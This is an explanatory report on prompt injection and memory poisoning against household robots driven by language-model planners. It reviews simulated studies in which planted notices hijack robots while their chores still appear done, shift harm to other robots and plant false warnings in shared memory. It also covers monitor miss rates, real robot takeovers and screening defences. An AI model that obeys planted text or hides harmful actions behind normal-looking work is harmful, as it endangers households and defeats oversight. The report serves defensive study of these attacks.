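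The attacker's main obstacle is getting access to the model's training. *TRAP* (2026), which attacks robots with specially designed printed patches, presents its method as more realistic because it doesn't assume such access. A commercial supplier also risks its reputation, contract and customers, whereas a leaflet can be left anonymously. An anonymous contributor to a public collection of recordings runs less risk than a supplier.

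With one poisoned add-on, an attacker could reach every robot that uses it. But a supplier doesn't know the layout of any particular home, so he can't train the add-on to send the robot to this man's hall cupboard. He would need a plan that works almost anywhere, such as swapping the two objects in a request, as the hidden module in *TrojanRobot* did.

The attacker also has to get the trigger into the house. A made-up word could arrive on a leaflet or in a message, provided the robot's software includes that text in the request, but the attacker would then face most of the difficulties of planting text. A watch or a potted plant is already in many homes, but the attacker can't choose when it will make the robot misbehave, and a tester is more likely to have already come across it.

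## Why might the household not notice?

The man will probably notice if the pills don't arrive at nine, but he has much less reason to check on a robot that brings them on time and also does something for an attacker. Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi found in *When Prompts Control Robots* that planted text can make a robot do both, at least in a simulator.

Their study, from August 2026, covers 252 runs in one simulated kitchen. The planner was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and newer models often resist planted text better. Anthropic commissioned a July 2026 test of software agents, reported in its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Attacks through outside material succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models without added safeguards, and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access. The kitchen study therefore can't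 show how often an attack would work on a robot with a current model. It is more useful for showing how a successful attack can go unnoticed.

### One robot, two jobs

The robots ran on LLaMAR, planning software designed to control several robots at once (Orozco, Nayak and colleagues, 2024). At each step, the version in the kitchen study calls the language model three times. The first call lists subtasks, the second chooses each robot's next action, and the third judges which subtasks are finished. The second call also updates a shared memory, a running plain-text summary of what the robots have observed and done.

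In the first phase, a single robot had 30 steps to put bread, a lettuce and a tomato in the fridge. The researchers planted an instruction to do something else, which in most runs was either to break a mug and an egg or to shut a knife in the microwave. They put it at the end of the owner's order (direct injection) or among the robot's observations, as if the robot had read a notice in the kitchen (indirect injection). They ran each combination five times. A separate program without a language model checked what had happened in the simulator, and the researchers sorted the runs into four outcomes:

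| Outcome | Food put away | Attacker's job done | Runs out of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full hijack | No | Yes | 44 (55%) |
| Both completed | Yes | Yes | 10 (12.5%) |
| Denial of service | No | No | 20 (25%) |
| Injection resisted | Yes | No | 6 (7.5%) |

An owner who checks only whether the food is in the fridge would be satisfied with 16 of these runs. In ten of those, the robot had also acted on the attacker's instructions.

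An attack could count as a success even if the robot did only part of what the attacker wanted. When the attacker tried to make the robot break the mug and egg, 34 runs counted as successes, but the published rates imply that the robot broke only 43 of the 68 objects in those runs.

The wording of the instruction had a large effect on whether the owner's task got finished. The table covers ten runs for each wording, half of them direct and half indirect, and excludes the knife. The attack success rate here is the share of the attacker's listed actions that the robot completed:

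| Wording | Attack success rate | Food put away | Median step at which the robot first turned to the attacker's job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain order | 35% | 7 of 10 | 20 |
| Claim to override the task with higher authority | 50% | 0 of 10 | 0.5 |
| Fake safety notice | 65% | 2 of 10 | 6 |
| False report that the fridge is faulty, with an order to use the bin | 10% | 0 of 10 | Not given |
| Text in the format of robot commands | 65% | 3 of 10 | 2.5 |

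Claims of authority would be among the easiest attacks to notice, because the robot abandoned its task almost immediately and put nothing in the fridge. The false report about the fridge mostly left it unable to do either job. After the fake safety notice, the robot went back to the food in all ten runs, but often ran out of steps before finishing.

Indirect injection was also harder to notice than direct injection. Across all wordings and both kinds of job, the robot put the food away in 12 of 40 runs with indirect injection, compared with 4 of 40 with direct injection. When the fake safety notice appeared in the robot's observations, the robot typically turned to the mug and egg at step 11, compared with step 1 when the same text was part of the order.

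The choice of channel made little difference to the mug and egg job unless the instruction was a plain order, which had an attack success rate of 20% as an observation and 50% as part of the owner's task. Nagaraja and colleagues put the difference for the other wordings at 10 percentage points or less, but their results for the faulty fridge wording differ by 20 points. The channel mattered a great deal for the knife job, which takes four steps in the right order. The average attack success rate there was 15% through observations and 45% through the owner's task.

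The researchers say the owner's order carries more weight than a notice because all three calls to the model include the order, while a notice reaches only the call that chooses actions. This can't be entirely right, because in a later experiment the first call turned a notice into subtasks. The order may carry more weight simply because it is labelled as the task.

### Damage that looks like clumsiness

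In the second phase, the robot's task was to put a plate, a mug and a bowl in the fridge, and the planted instruction was to break the mug. The robot broke the mug in 19 of 20 runs, each time before trying to put it away. In all five runs with the fake safety notice among its observations, it then put away the plate and the bowl.

An owner would find two of the three items in the fridge and the third in pieces, which could look like clumsiness. In those five runs, the robot put away 67% of the items, slightly more than its average of 60% without an attack.

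The robot also did better under attack on a third task, slicing bread, lettuce, a tomato and an egg. It finished the task in two of ten normal runs and in four of five runs with the fake notice, which seems to have directed it to the egg sooner. But the simulator allows a robot to slice an already broken egg, so this improvement wouldn't carry over to a real kitchen.

### When another robot does the damage

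Few homes have two robots that share a planner, but a manufacturer could well connect a home-help robot to a vacuum cleaner. The third phase put two or three robots in the kitchen, named Alice, Bob and Charlie. LLaMAR chose all their actions in a single call to the language model, which listed Alice's observations first, then Bob's, then Charlie's. The researchers used only the fake safety notice and the mug-and-egg job:

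| Robots | Where the planted text went | Other robots that did harm | Both jobs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob | Alice's observations | Bob, in 5 of 5 runs | 3 of 5 |
| Alice and Bob | Bob's observations | None | 0 of 5 |
| Alice and Bob | Both robots' observations | Not applicable | 3 of 5 |
| Alice and Bob | The owner's order | Not applicable | 1 of 5 |
| Alice, Bob and Charlie | Alice's observations | Bob and Charlie, in 3 of 5 runs each | 2 of 5 |
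| Alice, Bob and Charlie | Charlie's observations | None | 4 of 5 |

In total, the robots completed both jobs in 13 of 30 runs (43.3%). Whenever they put all the food away, they also did something for the attacker.

The increase from 12.5% to 43.3% is partly due to the choice of wording. The single-robot figure includes runs with claims of authority and false reports about the fridge, which always stopped the robot from finishing the owner's task. With the fake notice and the mug-and-egg job, a single robot put the food away in two of ten runs, so 43.3% should be compared with at most 20%.

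When only Alice's observations contained the notice, the language model gave most of the harmful work to Bob. Bob averaged 2.0 harmful moves per run, compared with 0.6 for Alice, who carried on with the food. Someone investigating the broken mug would suspect Bob, whose camera had captured nothing unusual.

The harm spread only to robots later in the list. Nagaraja and colleagues explain that when the notice is in Bob's observations, the model has already chosen Alice's action before it reaches the notice. But a language model processes its whole input before it produces the first word of its answer, so the notice was available for both choices. The model may instead tend to give extra work to robots later in the list, since Bob made three times as many harmful moves as Alice even when both robots' observations contained the notice.

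The other robots can also make up for the work a robot neglects while it does the attacker's job. When the notice was in Bob's observations, Alice's useful actions rose from 16.6 to 22.4 per run. The three-robot team put all the food away in four of five runs when Charlie was under attack, and in only two of five when no robot was. With so few runs, chance could easily explain the difference, but an owner who judged the team by its results would have had no reason to suspect Charlie.

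### False memories behind normal behaviour

The researchers tried to stop the spread by giving each robot its own call to the language model for choosing actions. In new runs with the notice in Alice's observations, Bob did harm in three of five runs with the shared call and in none with separate calls. The same shared-call test had earlier produced harm by Bob in all five runs, which shows how much results from such small samples vary. With separate calls, Alice's harmful moves rose from 0.8 to 4.4 per run because Alice could no longer pass them to Bob. When both robots' observations contained the notice, Bob did harm in all five runs, whether the calls were shared or separate.

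The robots still shared a list of subtasks and a memory. The researchers tried to reach Bob through these with 11 revised notices, running each once. All 11 got harmful subtasks into the shared list, but Bob never carried one out. The owner's order was in a separate field, and the model followed that order when the list differed from it.

A twelfth notice presented breaking the egg as a way to protect the food that Bob was carrying. It worked in a trial run, so the researchers repeated it five times:

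| What the researchers found | Runs out of 5 |
|---|---|
| The false warning in Bob's memory | 5 |
| The false warning in Bob's written reasoning | 4 |
| Bob broke the egg | 1 |

The model call that chose Alice's actions wrote the warning into the shared memory, and the call for Bob then included it. In most runs, the model began to justify ordinary trips to the fridge as protecting the food. This changed nothing in the kitchen as long as Bob had food to put away. In the one run where Bob broke the egg, he did so at step 26, and the food had been in the fridge since step 13 or earlier. In two other runs, the team finished by step 10, but the model filled the remaining time with trips to drawers and cabinets.

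Nagaraja and colleagues suggest ending a robot's session as soon as it finishes its task, which would have prevented the breakage in that run. But a household robot gets new chores every day, and a false warning can sit unused in its long-term memory until a chore makes it relevant.

### Can written reasoning reveal the attack?

Nagaraja and colleagues call the runs with false reasoning but correct actions an "invisible reasoning hijack", which they say only the model's written reasoning can reveal. But the false warning was also in Bob's memory, in plain text, in all five runs. Someone reading the memory would have found it in one more run than someone reading the reasoning.

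A model's written reasoning may also justify a decision it had already made, as may have happened in the fruit-sorting test. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists other ways the reasoning can misrepresent how the model reached its decision, such as messages hidden in the text. It found that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of tests for these problems. In the kitchen, the model may have mentioned protecting the food only because the warning was in its input, and might have chosen the same trips to the fridge without it. An explanation that looks normal is also weak evidence that nothing is wrong, since a planted instruction could affect a decision without being mentioned.

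The robot's written reasoning might still be useful for spotting bad behaviour. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues for testing whether reasoning is accurate separately from whether it helps a monitor catch bad behaviour. In the run where Bob broke the egg, the false warning appeared in the reasoning 20 steps earlier, which would have left plenty of time to step in.

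Nagaraja and colleagues propose flagging a robot when its reasoning mentions a threat that is absent from its own observations. This suits robots that use only their current observations. But a robot with long-term memory routinely refers to things it can't currently see, and for the pill-box robot, "the pills are in the hall cupboard" is the same kind of remark as "the pills are on the kitchen shelf".

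### Watching what the robots do

The researchers also propose monitoring the robot and flagging any physical action that the owner's task doesn't call for. This would catch a robot breaking a mug while putting food away, but probably not one opening the hall cupboard while fetching pills, because a search for the pill box could reasonably include the cupboard.

They did not build or test this monitor, but Anthropic has a similar one for its programming assistant, Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a second language model that checks many of the assistant's actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the proposed actions, but not the assistant's reasoning, which might lead it to approve something dangerous. It raised false alarms on 0.4% of 10,000 real actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had allowed.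 In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

These are the developer's own figures, and an outside test was much less favourable. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, researchers from HKUST and ETH Zurich tested the monitor in 128 scenarios that varied in how precise the request was and how much damage a mistake could do. It missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked and wrongly flagged 19.8% of the harmless ones. Household requests are rarely precise, so the outside test may be the better guide to a home robot.

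If robots work together, someone also has to trace harmful work back to its source, which Nagaraja and colleagues call delegation monitoring. Without it, a monitor would catch Bob breaking the egg but clear Alice, and the notice would stay in place. Tracing is difficult even with complete logs. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested automated methods on failures from 127 teams of software agents. These were ordinary failures in which nobody was trying to shift the blame. The best method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the decisive step 14.2% of the time.

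### What people at home would notice

A robot's owner is often elsewhere while it works. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review of what robots can do, describes this as part of the appeal, because a robot that works while its owner is out could be five times slower without losing its value. When the owner returns, they see only the results, such as a full fridge or a broken mug.

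Broken and misplaced objects are normal with today's robots. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*, a chapter of the 2026 AI Index, puts robots' success rate on household tasks at 12%. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* traces the figure to BEHAVIOR-1K, a test built around 1,000 household activities, where the best team fully completed 12.4% of tasks. BEHAVIOR-1K is a simulation, although the Stanford chapter refers to real household tasks. An unfamiliar situation, a faulty part and an attack can all cause the same physical failure, according to *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026).

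A failed chore is weak evidence that someone has tampered with a robot. In the kitchen study, a single robot failed to put all the food away in 3 of 10 normal runs and in 64 of 80 runs under attack, so failure was about 2.7 times as likely under attack. Suppose an owner believes there is one chance in 1,000 that someone has tampered with his robot. As a rough estimate, a failed chore should raise that to only about 2.7 in 1,000, so he would be right to assume an ordinary mistake.

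People also tend to blame strange behaviour on technical problems. *Studying Breakdowns in Interactions with Smart Speakers* (2019) describes a man whose smart lights came on while he was on holiday. He blamed an update, though he wasn't sure whether the lights or the speaker had received it. The volunteers who talked to a fake Alexa blamed a bug. Owners of commercial robots have also failed to notice when their robots were actually compromised.

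In a shared home, people may also assume that a robot is acting oddly because someone else in the house told it to. *REX* (2024) gave participants a written scene in which a user asks a robot to clean the kitchen table. Somebody else in the house has told it to leave the table alone, so it cleans the counter instead, based on the user's routine. Participants found it unclear where the robot had got its information. If the pill-box robot went to the hall cupboard, the man might think his daughter had asked it to.

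Even a log that nobody can secretly alter could settle such questions only if somebody reads it. Research on smart speakers suggests that many people wouldn't think to look. *Users' Activity Logs* (2026) cites a study in which many owners were surprised that the company permanently saved their voice interactions. *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020) describes a survey of 116 users, only a few of whom had ever deleted a recording. Neither result measures how often people read their logs, but an owner who doesn't know that a log exists won't check it. Detailed logs can also harm the people they record. In another study, two participants used a speaker's recordings to monitor others.

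### Why most alarms would be false

The manufacturer could instead use software to monitor the robot and alert the owner when an action looks suspicious. This is difficult because nearly everything a robot does is harmless.

Take an invented example. A robot performs 200 actions a day, or 12,000 in 60 days, and exactly one of them is malicious. The monitor detects 90% of malicious actions and raises a false alarm for 1% of harmless ones. Let *b* be the share of actions that are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate. The chance that any given alarm is right is:

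*db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Over the 60 days, the monitor raises about 11,999 × 0.01 ≈ 120 false alarms and an average of 0.9 true ones, so the chance that any given alarm is true is 0.9 / 120.9, or about 0.7%. The owner would get about two false alarms a day, and the monitor might still miss the one malicious action.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same argument about computer intrusions and concluded that the false alarm rate limits a detection system. In the example, raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% would barely change the result. For even half of the alarms to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 13,000.

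The invented 1% is not especially pessimistic. At the rates Anthropic measured for its coding monitor, the same 60 days would produce about 48 false alarms, and 1.7% of all alarms would be correct. The monitor in *OGAM* (2026), which looks for failures rather than attacks in vision-language-action models, is tuned so that it mistakenly stops about 5% of successful runs.

Owners would probably stop paying attention to the robot's requests for approval. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, with the share at about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic used the results to promote its automatic monitor. But the household in the example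 would get more than 50 false alarms in less than a month, and a man waiting for his pills has a good reason to approve whatever the robot asks.

A second monitor could check each alarm before it reaches the owner. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, about one false alarm would remain in 60 days, and an alarm would be correct about 40% of the time. The chance of catching the malicious action would fall from 90% to 81%. But two monitors built on similar language models would probably share many of their mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

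It would help the owner more if the robot made the same wrong trip every night, because there would then be 60 malicious actions instead of one. The original monitor would raise about 54 true alarms alongside 119 false ones, so 31% of alarms would be right, and the true ones would all be about the hall cupboard at nine in the evening. This assumes that the monitor has an independent 90% chance of catching the trip each night, but if it classifies the trip as a normal errand on Monday, it will probably do so for the rest of the week.

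## Has this happened to robots outside the laboratory?

As of December 2026, there seems to be no public report of anyone using a planted instruction on a robot in a real home. It could already have happened, though, if owners would have trouble noticing one. Researchers have taken over a commercial humanoid by speaking to it. Outsiders have also got into home robots through ordinary security flaws, without having to mislead a language model.

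### The humanoid at GEEKCon

The takeover by voice happened in late 2025 at GEEKCon, a security contest in Shanghai. Qu Shipei and Xu Zikai, from the research group DARKNAVY, gave the robot a spoken command that exploited a flaw in its built-in AI agent. The technology blog Fanatical Futurist (2025) identifies the robot as a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, priced at around 100,000 yuan ($14,200). Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands* reports that the robot then transmitted the attack to a second robot that had no network connection, and that the researchers controlled that one too within minutes.

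Slashdot's summary describes the link between the robots only as short-range wireless, which could mean Bluetooth, local Wi-Fi or another radio. Being offline did not protect the second robot. An owner who disconnects a home robot from the internet may likewise leave its other radios on.

Yicai Global's *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* describes how Qu also took over a Unitree humanoid in a demonstration for a reporter. After about a minute, the light on the robot's head turned from blue to red and it stopped responding to its controller. On Qu's command, it then rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist. An owner would probably notice all of this if they were in the same room, but not if they were out.

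Qu's colleague Xiao told Yicai Global that the hacker first gains remote control, then bypasses the official controller and drives the motors directly. These commands don't pass through the planner, so its training to refuse violent requests offers no protection. Xiao's team also took control of a four-legged robot from another Chinese maker, Deep Robotics, within an hour, while testing it for low-level security flaws.

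### Prompt injection, a software flaw or both?

The spoken step seems to have combined the two. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk at a hacker congress in Germany in December 2025, Qu, Xu and Xiao described how one spoken or typed sentence got them past the restrictions on a Unitree humanoid's AI agent. From there, they could run their own programs on the robot with the highest system privileges. The Chaos Computer Club, which organises the congress, calls this prompt injection in its programme. The talk's abstract doesn't mention GEEKCon, but the researchers, the manufacturer and the type of attack are the same, so the flaw probably is too.

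heise online's *39C3*, a report on the talk, explains that Unitree's G1 humanoid uses ChatGPT's language model to interpret voice commands and translate them into actions. The researchers' sentences led the model to issue system commands, which the robot executed. A language model can only produce text, so the sentence alone could not have taken over the robot. Some other piece of software had to accept the model's output as a system command and run it with full privileges.

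The same sentence would do much less harm if the planner could only choose from a fixed library of skills. It might send the pill-box robot to the wrong room, but it couldn't make the robot install a program. Limiting what the agent may execute is ordinary engineering, and it would have blocked the worst part of DARKNAVY's attack. It would not stop the leaflet attack, which only requires the robot to open a cupboard, because the robot has to be able to do that anyway.

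Qu and colleagues call the spoken step a jailbreak. If a visitor says the sentence to take control of the robot from its owner, the step is also direct injection.

The researchers combined this with a flaw in Unitree's cloud service. In their abstract, they claim complete control over any Unitree robot connected to the internet, but in their summary for the congress programme, they claim it only for the G1. They also unlocked advanced movements that Unitree had disabled on consumer models, so an intruder might get a robot to do things its owner can't. According to heise online, Unitree said that another flaw presented in the talk could be fixed only in the next generation of hardware. Current owners would have to live with that flaw or replace the robot.

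DARKNAVY's work is the best evidence that an attack through language can succeed on a robot anyone can buy. But the researchers chose the robot, prepared the sentence and spoke it to the robot themselves. The abstract of their talk gives no success rate and describes a direct attack, so it doesn't show whether a commercial robot would follow an instruction it came across on a label or in a message.

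### Break-ins to robot vacuums

Malicious hackers have taken over robots in people's homes at least once. In May 2024, they got into Deebot X2 vacuums, made by the Chinese company Ecovacs, in several American cities and shouted racist abuse through the speakers. An owner in Minnesota told Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC, that his vacuum had started making noises like a broken radio signal. He assumed it was a glitch, reset his password and restarted the vacuum, but it soon began moving again and he heard the abuse.

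Ecovacs blamed the break-in on passwords that the attackers had obtained elsewhere and tried on its customers' accounts. Security researchers had already shown that people could bypass the PIN protecting the camera feed, because only the phone app checked it. The owner in Minnesota learned of the break-in because the intruders wanted him to hear them. If they had watched silently, he might have kept thinking it was a glitch.

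In early 2026, the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal accidentally gained access to robot vacuums in many more homes. He wanted to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller, so he used an AI coding assistant to work out how it communicated with DJI's servers. He then extracted the digital token that proved he owned the vacuum. According to Lichtenberg (2026), the servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries.

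He could open live camera and microphone feeds and get floor plans of strangers' homes. He could also drive the vacuums, and he told The Verge he had tried this with a friend (article reposted as Digitpatrox's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*). According to DroneXL (2026), the server checked that he was a genuine customer but didn't check which devices belonged to him. A post quoted in Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* puts the number of robots at over 10,000, possibly because DJI's home batteries used the same servers.

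DJI fixed this flaw with two automatic updates, on 8 and 10 February. By its own account, in DroneDJ (2026), it had found the flaw internally in late January, before two researchers reported it. Outsiders could therefore still use the flaw for about two weeks after DJI knew of it, as well as for however long it had existed before. DJI did not fix a separate flaw in the PIN protection until late February. It also paid $30,000 to a researcher it did not name. DroneXL's *Sammy Hacked 7,000 ROMO Vacuums. DJI Paid Him* (2026) identifies him as Azdoufal, who had shown The Verge the payment email.

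An intruder can be just as hard to notice in a companion robot. The security lab Modux found a flaw in the Enabot Ebo Air, a small wheeled robot that entertains families and pets. An attacker could use it to drive the robot around, record video and talk to people in the house without the owner knowing, according to Which?'s *Enabot Ebo Air smart robot hacking flaw found, and fixed*.

### Unitree's Bluetooth flaw and data collection

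In September 2025, a few months before the DARKNAVY talk, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw called UniPwn in Unitree's humanoids and four-legged robots. It let anyone within Bluetooth range gain full control of a robot through the connection that owners use to set up Wi-Fi. According to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, the robots relied on built-in encryption keys that had become public, and ran commands hidden in the network details without checking them.

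The published demonstration only restarted the robot, but an infected robot could also infect others within wireless range. Hackaday (2025) calls the attack one of the first public ones to work across an entire line of robots. The researchers went public after Unitree stopped replying to them, and the company later said it had fixed most of the problems.

More routes into the G1 came to light in August 2026. Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* reports that Unitree's cloud service would decrypt a robot's key for anyone with a free account, without checking who owned the robot. DJI's servers had much the same flaw. A separate flaw in the G1 EDU let someone on a nearby network run any command without logging in. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), the entry in a Spanish vulnerability database, traces part of this flaw to a feature for uploading knowledge files to what appears to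 be the robot's chat software. An attacker could use the feature to plant a program, which is a conventional break-in. Someone might also try to use it to plant false facts, though the entry does not describe that.

A robot can also send out information with no intruder involved. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) found that the G1 was sending data to outside servers without notifying users or getting their explicit consent. Because the robot did this in normal operation, a monitor that had learned its usual behaviour would not have flagged it. The researchers also installed an AI hacking agent on the robot and used it to map the manufacturer's cloud systems in preparation for an attack. A compromised humanoid could therefore endanger other computers as well as the household.

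### Remote access that restored itself

In May 2026, Makris reported serious flaws in yard robots made by Yarbo. The company had built remote connections into the robots for diagnosing faults, and the robots shared passwords, so a leak affecting one could expose the rest. Other software on the robot restarted the remote connection when it stopped and restored certain files if someone deleted them, so an owner who removed the connection could have wrongly believed the problem was over.

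Yarbo (2026) accepted the core findings and conceded that its first response had not reflected how serious they were. Its co-founder wrote that the self-repair was meant to protect important files from accidental damage, never to provide remote access. The company said it had temporarily disabled the diagnostic connections and reset the shared passwords. It also promised to give each robot its own credentials and to allow remote access only with the user's permission.

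Yarbo asked customers who kept their robots offline to reconnect them briefly to receive the security update. Owners who had disconnected their robots for safety would therefore be among the last to get it.

### A toy with false memories

The incident closest to memory poisoning also involves Azdoufal. In 2026, he bought an Eiliko, a small talking companion robot made by the Chinese company Energize Lab. The robot sends everything it hears to the company's servers, where Alibaba's Qwen language model generates the replies. Cybernews' *Eilik AI robot exposes over 8 million private chats* reports that some of these systems did not require a login, so a stranger could read conversations, switch the robot to another AI model, and rewrite its instructions.

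TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) retells how Azdoufal tried this on a robot that a reporter for The Verge had bought in August. After he altered its memory and how its language model responded, the robot called him Martha and told him that a car crash had killed his parents and that the Earth was flat. When he said a teacher disagreed, the robot claimed to have checked for itself. It still warned against getting into a stranger's car, but in a later test it gave sexually explicit, coercive commands.

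This shows a commercial robot presenting planted falsehoods as its own knowledge. Until then, researchers had mostly studied this problem in software assistants. But Azdoufal wrote directly to the company's systems, so he didn't have to get the robot to save a sentence it had heard or read, which is the hardest step in the leaflet attack. He also changed more than the memory, so the test can't show how much effect the false memories would have had alone.

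Azdoufal says owners would get no sign that a different AI system was answering them. They would presumably notice if the robot argued that the Earth is flat, but a false statement about where somebody keeps their pills would be much harder to notice.

In the Eiliko case, Azdoufal also found that hackers had installed malicious software in March 2026 on a server that Energize Lab shared with two organisations in Pakistan. He believes they needed to get past only one more permission check to be able to replace the robots' software, though there is no evidence that they did. With that access, they could have changed every robot that downloaded the update, without going near any of the homes.

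Energize Lab was slow to respond. The Verge spent more than a month trying to reach the company, at ten email addresses and through LinkedIn, and received a vague promise and an automatic reply, according to Clubic's *Un robot jouet IA très mignon épinglé*. Of the 44 problems that Azdoufal could check remotely, 42 were still open long after the deadline he had given the company. Energize Lab eventually apologised. It said it had closed outside access, disabled the interface that could change the robot's replies and suspended long-term memory, TGRT Haber's *Sevimli yüzün arkasında büyük tehlike* reports. Suspending memory stops poisoned entries from influencing the robot, but it also removes the accurate information the robot had learned about its owner.

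### Why the lack of a public case means little

In both the Eiliko test and the Gemini demonstration that opened an apartment's windows, researchers targeted their own accounts or people who had agreed to take part. The people who broke into the Ecovacs vacuums meant harm, but they didn't use prompt injection.

Few homes have robots that plan from ordinary language, so attackers have had few targets. They have also had easier ways to attack homes. One token gave Azdoufal access to cameras in thousands of homes, whereas a leaflet with planted instructions has to reach each house and then change what the robot's planner does. An attacker who can't write software, or who wants to harm one particular person, might still prefer the leaflet.

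A successful attack would also be hard to recognise. Someone would have to notice it, rule out an ordinary fault and find the planted sentence, which could have been thrown away by then. Even then, the case would become public only if the owner, a researcher or a manufacturer legally required to report it came forward.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 homes each have a robot like the pill-box robot, and that attackers mislead ten of those robots in a year. If each case has an independent one-in-50 chance of becoming public, there is about an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) that none does. If attackers misled only one robot, the chance would be 98%. A year without reports would be likely in either case, so it would barely help to show whether attackers had misled one robot or ten.

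## Does screening what the robot hears and reads work?

The leaflet would do no harm if something removed its false sentence before the planner used it, or if the planner ignored it. Manufacturers can try this with methods ranging from simple software rules to special training for the planner. Each method stops some attacks, but a false statement about where a pill box is is among the hardest for any of them to catch.

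### What each method can decide

The simplest method is a fixed rule about format or range. Software can require that a medication time be a real time of day, that a destination be on the robot's list of places, or that a distance reading lie within the scanner's range. Persuasive wording can't change the result, because the rule doesn't interpret language. It will reject a dose at 27:00 or an order to drive 400 metres down the hallway. But the leaflet's claim passes, because the hall cupboard is a real place in the house. The fabricated scanner readings in Dorzhiev's experiment would probably have passed too, since a robot can have obstacles on every side.

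Developers can also add a warning to the planner's standing instructions, telling it not to take orders from labels, messages or web pages. *Spotlighting* adds markers that separate trusted from untrusted text. Microsoft uses it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. *Prompt sandwiching* repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the text doesn't bury it. These methods all depend on the planner following the warning, and the warning covers only orders, not a plain statement like the leaflet's. A warning to disregard everything in print would also make the planner ignore the man's own note on the fridge. Steinberg and Gal's seven standing instructions had the same problem with sound, because planners that distrusted all audio ignored nearly every genuine hazard.

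A *classifier* is a separate, usually small, model that labels text as safe or suspicious before the planner receives it. Its developers train it on harmless text and known attacks, so it is good at recognising text that resembles those attacks, such as a command to ignore earlier instructions. The leaflet is harder to catch because it resembles the harmless text. Homes are full of notes, labels and messages about where things are, and a classifier strict enough to flag the leaflet would flag most of those too. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports the same difficulty with office software. Many of the attacks that got past classifiers weren't obviously harmful and didn't openly try to override the user. One presented the attacker's goal as a new company rule about record-keeping.

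Classifiers can also do damage when they correctly detect an attack. PromptGuard, a widely tested one, discards the whole email or document it flags, including the parts the user needs. In one test described in Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026), it blocked most attacks, but the software agent it protected finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks. If the man's daughter forwarded a message containing one suspicious line, a filter like this would also discard her note about the new prescription.

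Finally, developers can train the model to rank its sources, so that the standing instructions outrank the user's request and the request outranks anything the model retrieves. OpenAI calls this an instruction hierarchy. It helps when two sources conflict. If the man asks for the pill box from the kitchen shelf, a well-trained planner should go to the shelf even if the leaflet gives a different location. But he asks only for his pill box, so his request doesn't conflict with the leaflet. Ranking would help here only if the robot also had the man's earlier statement about the shelf and a reliable record that it came from him.

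### An early test on a simulated robot

Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Prompt Injection Attack Against LLM-Integrated Mobile Robotic Systems*, tested a warning of this kind with GPT-4o. The model steered a simulated wheeled robot that had to find a red can in a room with walls, footballs and another robot moving at random. The model received a camera image, an image of the laser scanner's readings and a written instruction, which sometimes came from an attacker. Some attacks were openly harmful, such as an order to drive into a wall. Others sounded reasonable but would stop the robot from completing its task, such as an order to turn aside on seeing the can.

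The defence added a sentence to the model's standing instructions warning that the human instruction might come from an attacker. It also required the model to describe each input and state whether it was an attack before choosing a movement. Zhang and colleagues measured precision, the share of flagged instructions that were attacks, and recall, the share of attacks that the model flagged.

Without the defence, GPT-4o never flagged the reasonable-sounding attacks. With it, the model flagged 13% to 54% of them, depending on how often the attacks came. The defence helped less with the openly harmful orders, raising the share flagged from 19–33% to 21–40%. Even at best, the defended model missed nearly half of the attacks. Precision, the share of flags that were correct, was at least 80%, but this is partly because some runs contained only attacks, which made false alarms impossible.

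The paper's overall improvement of 30.8% is the average of two other averages and does not measure the fall in successful attacks. The first averages the relative improvements in precision, recall and a score that balances them, giving 37.1%. The second takes a 99.9% improvement in the robot's exploration score, subtracts 2.9% for longer prompts and answers and 23.9% for slower responses, and divides by three, giving 24.4%. The detection formula also divides by the undefended score, which was zero for the reasonable-sounding attacks, so their relative improvement can't be calculated in the usual way.

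The robot also had a fixed software check that compared the distance the model planned to travel with the scanner's reading and sent dangerous commands back for another try. This can keep the robot from hitting a wall no matter who gave the order, but it can't detect that the robot is driving safely away from the can.

### Counting the harmless orders that a defence refuses

A robot that refuses every order is immune to injection. To stop a defence from winning that way, Yeke, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJailBench*, paired a harmful goal with a harmless one for each of 590 images. For one kitchen scene, the harmful goal was to smash a water bottle against the counter and the harmless one was to put it in a drawer. If *S* is the share of attacks that the model rejects and *U* the share of harmless goals that it accepts, the combined score is:

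2*SU* / (*S* + *U*)

A robot that refuses everything has *S* = 100% and *U* = 0, so it scores zero.

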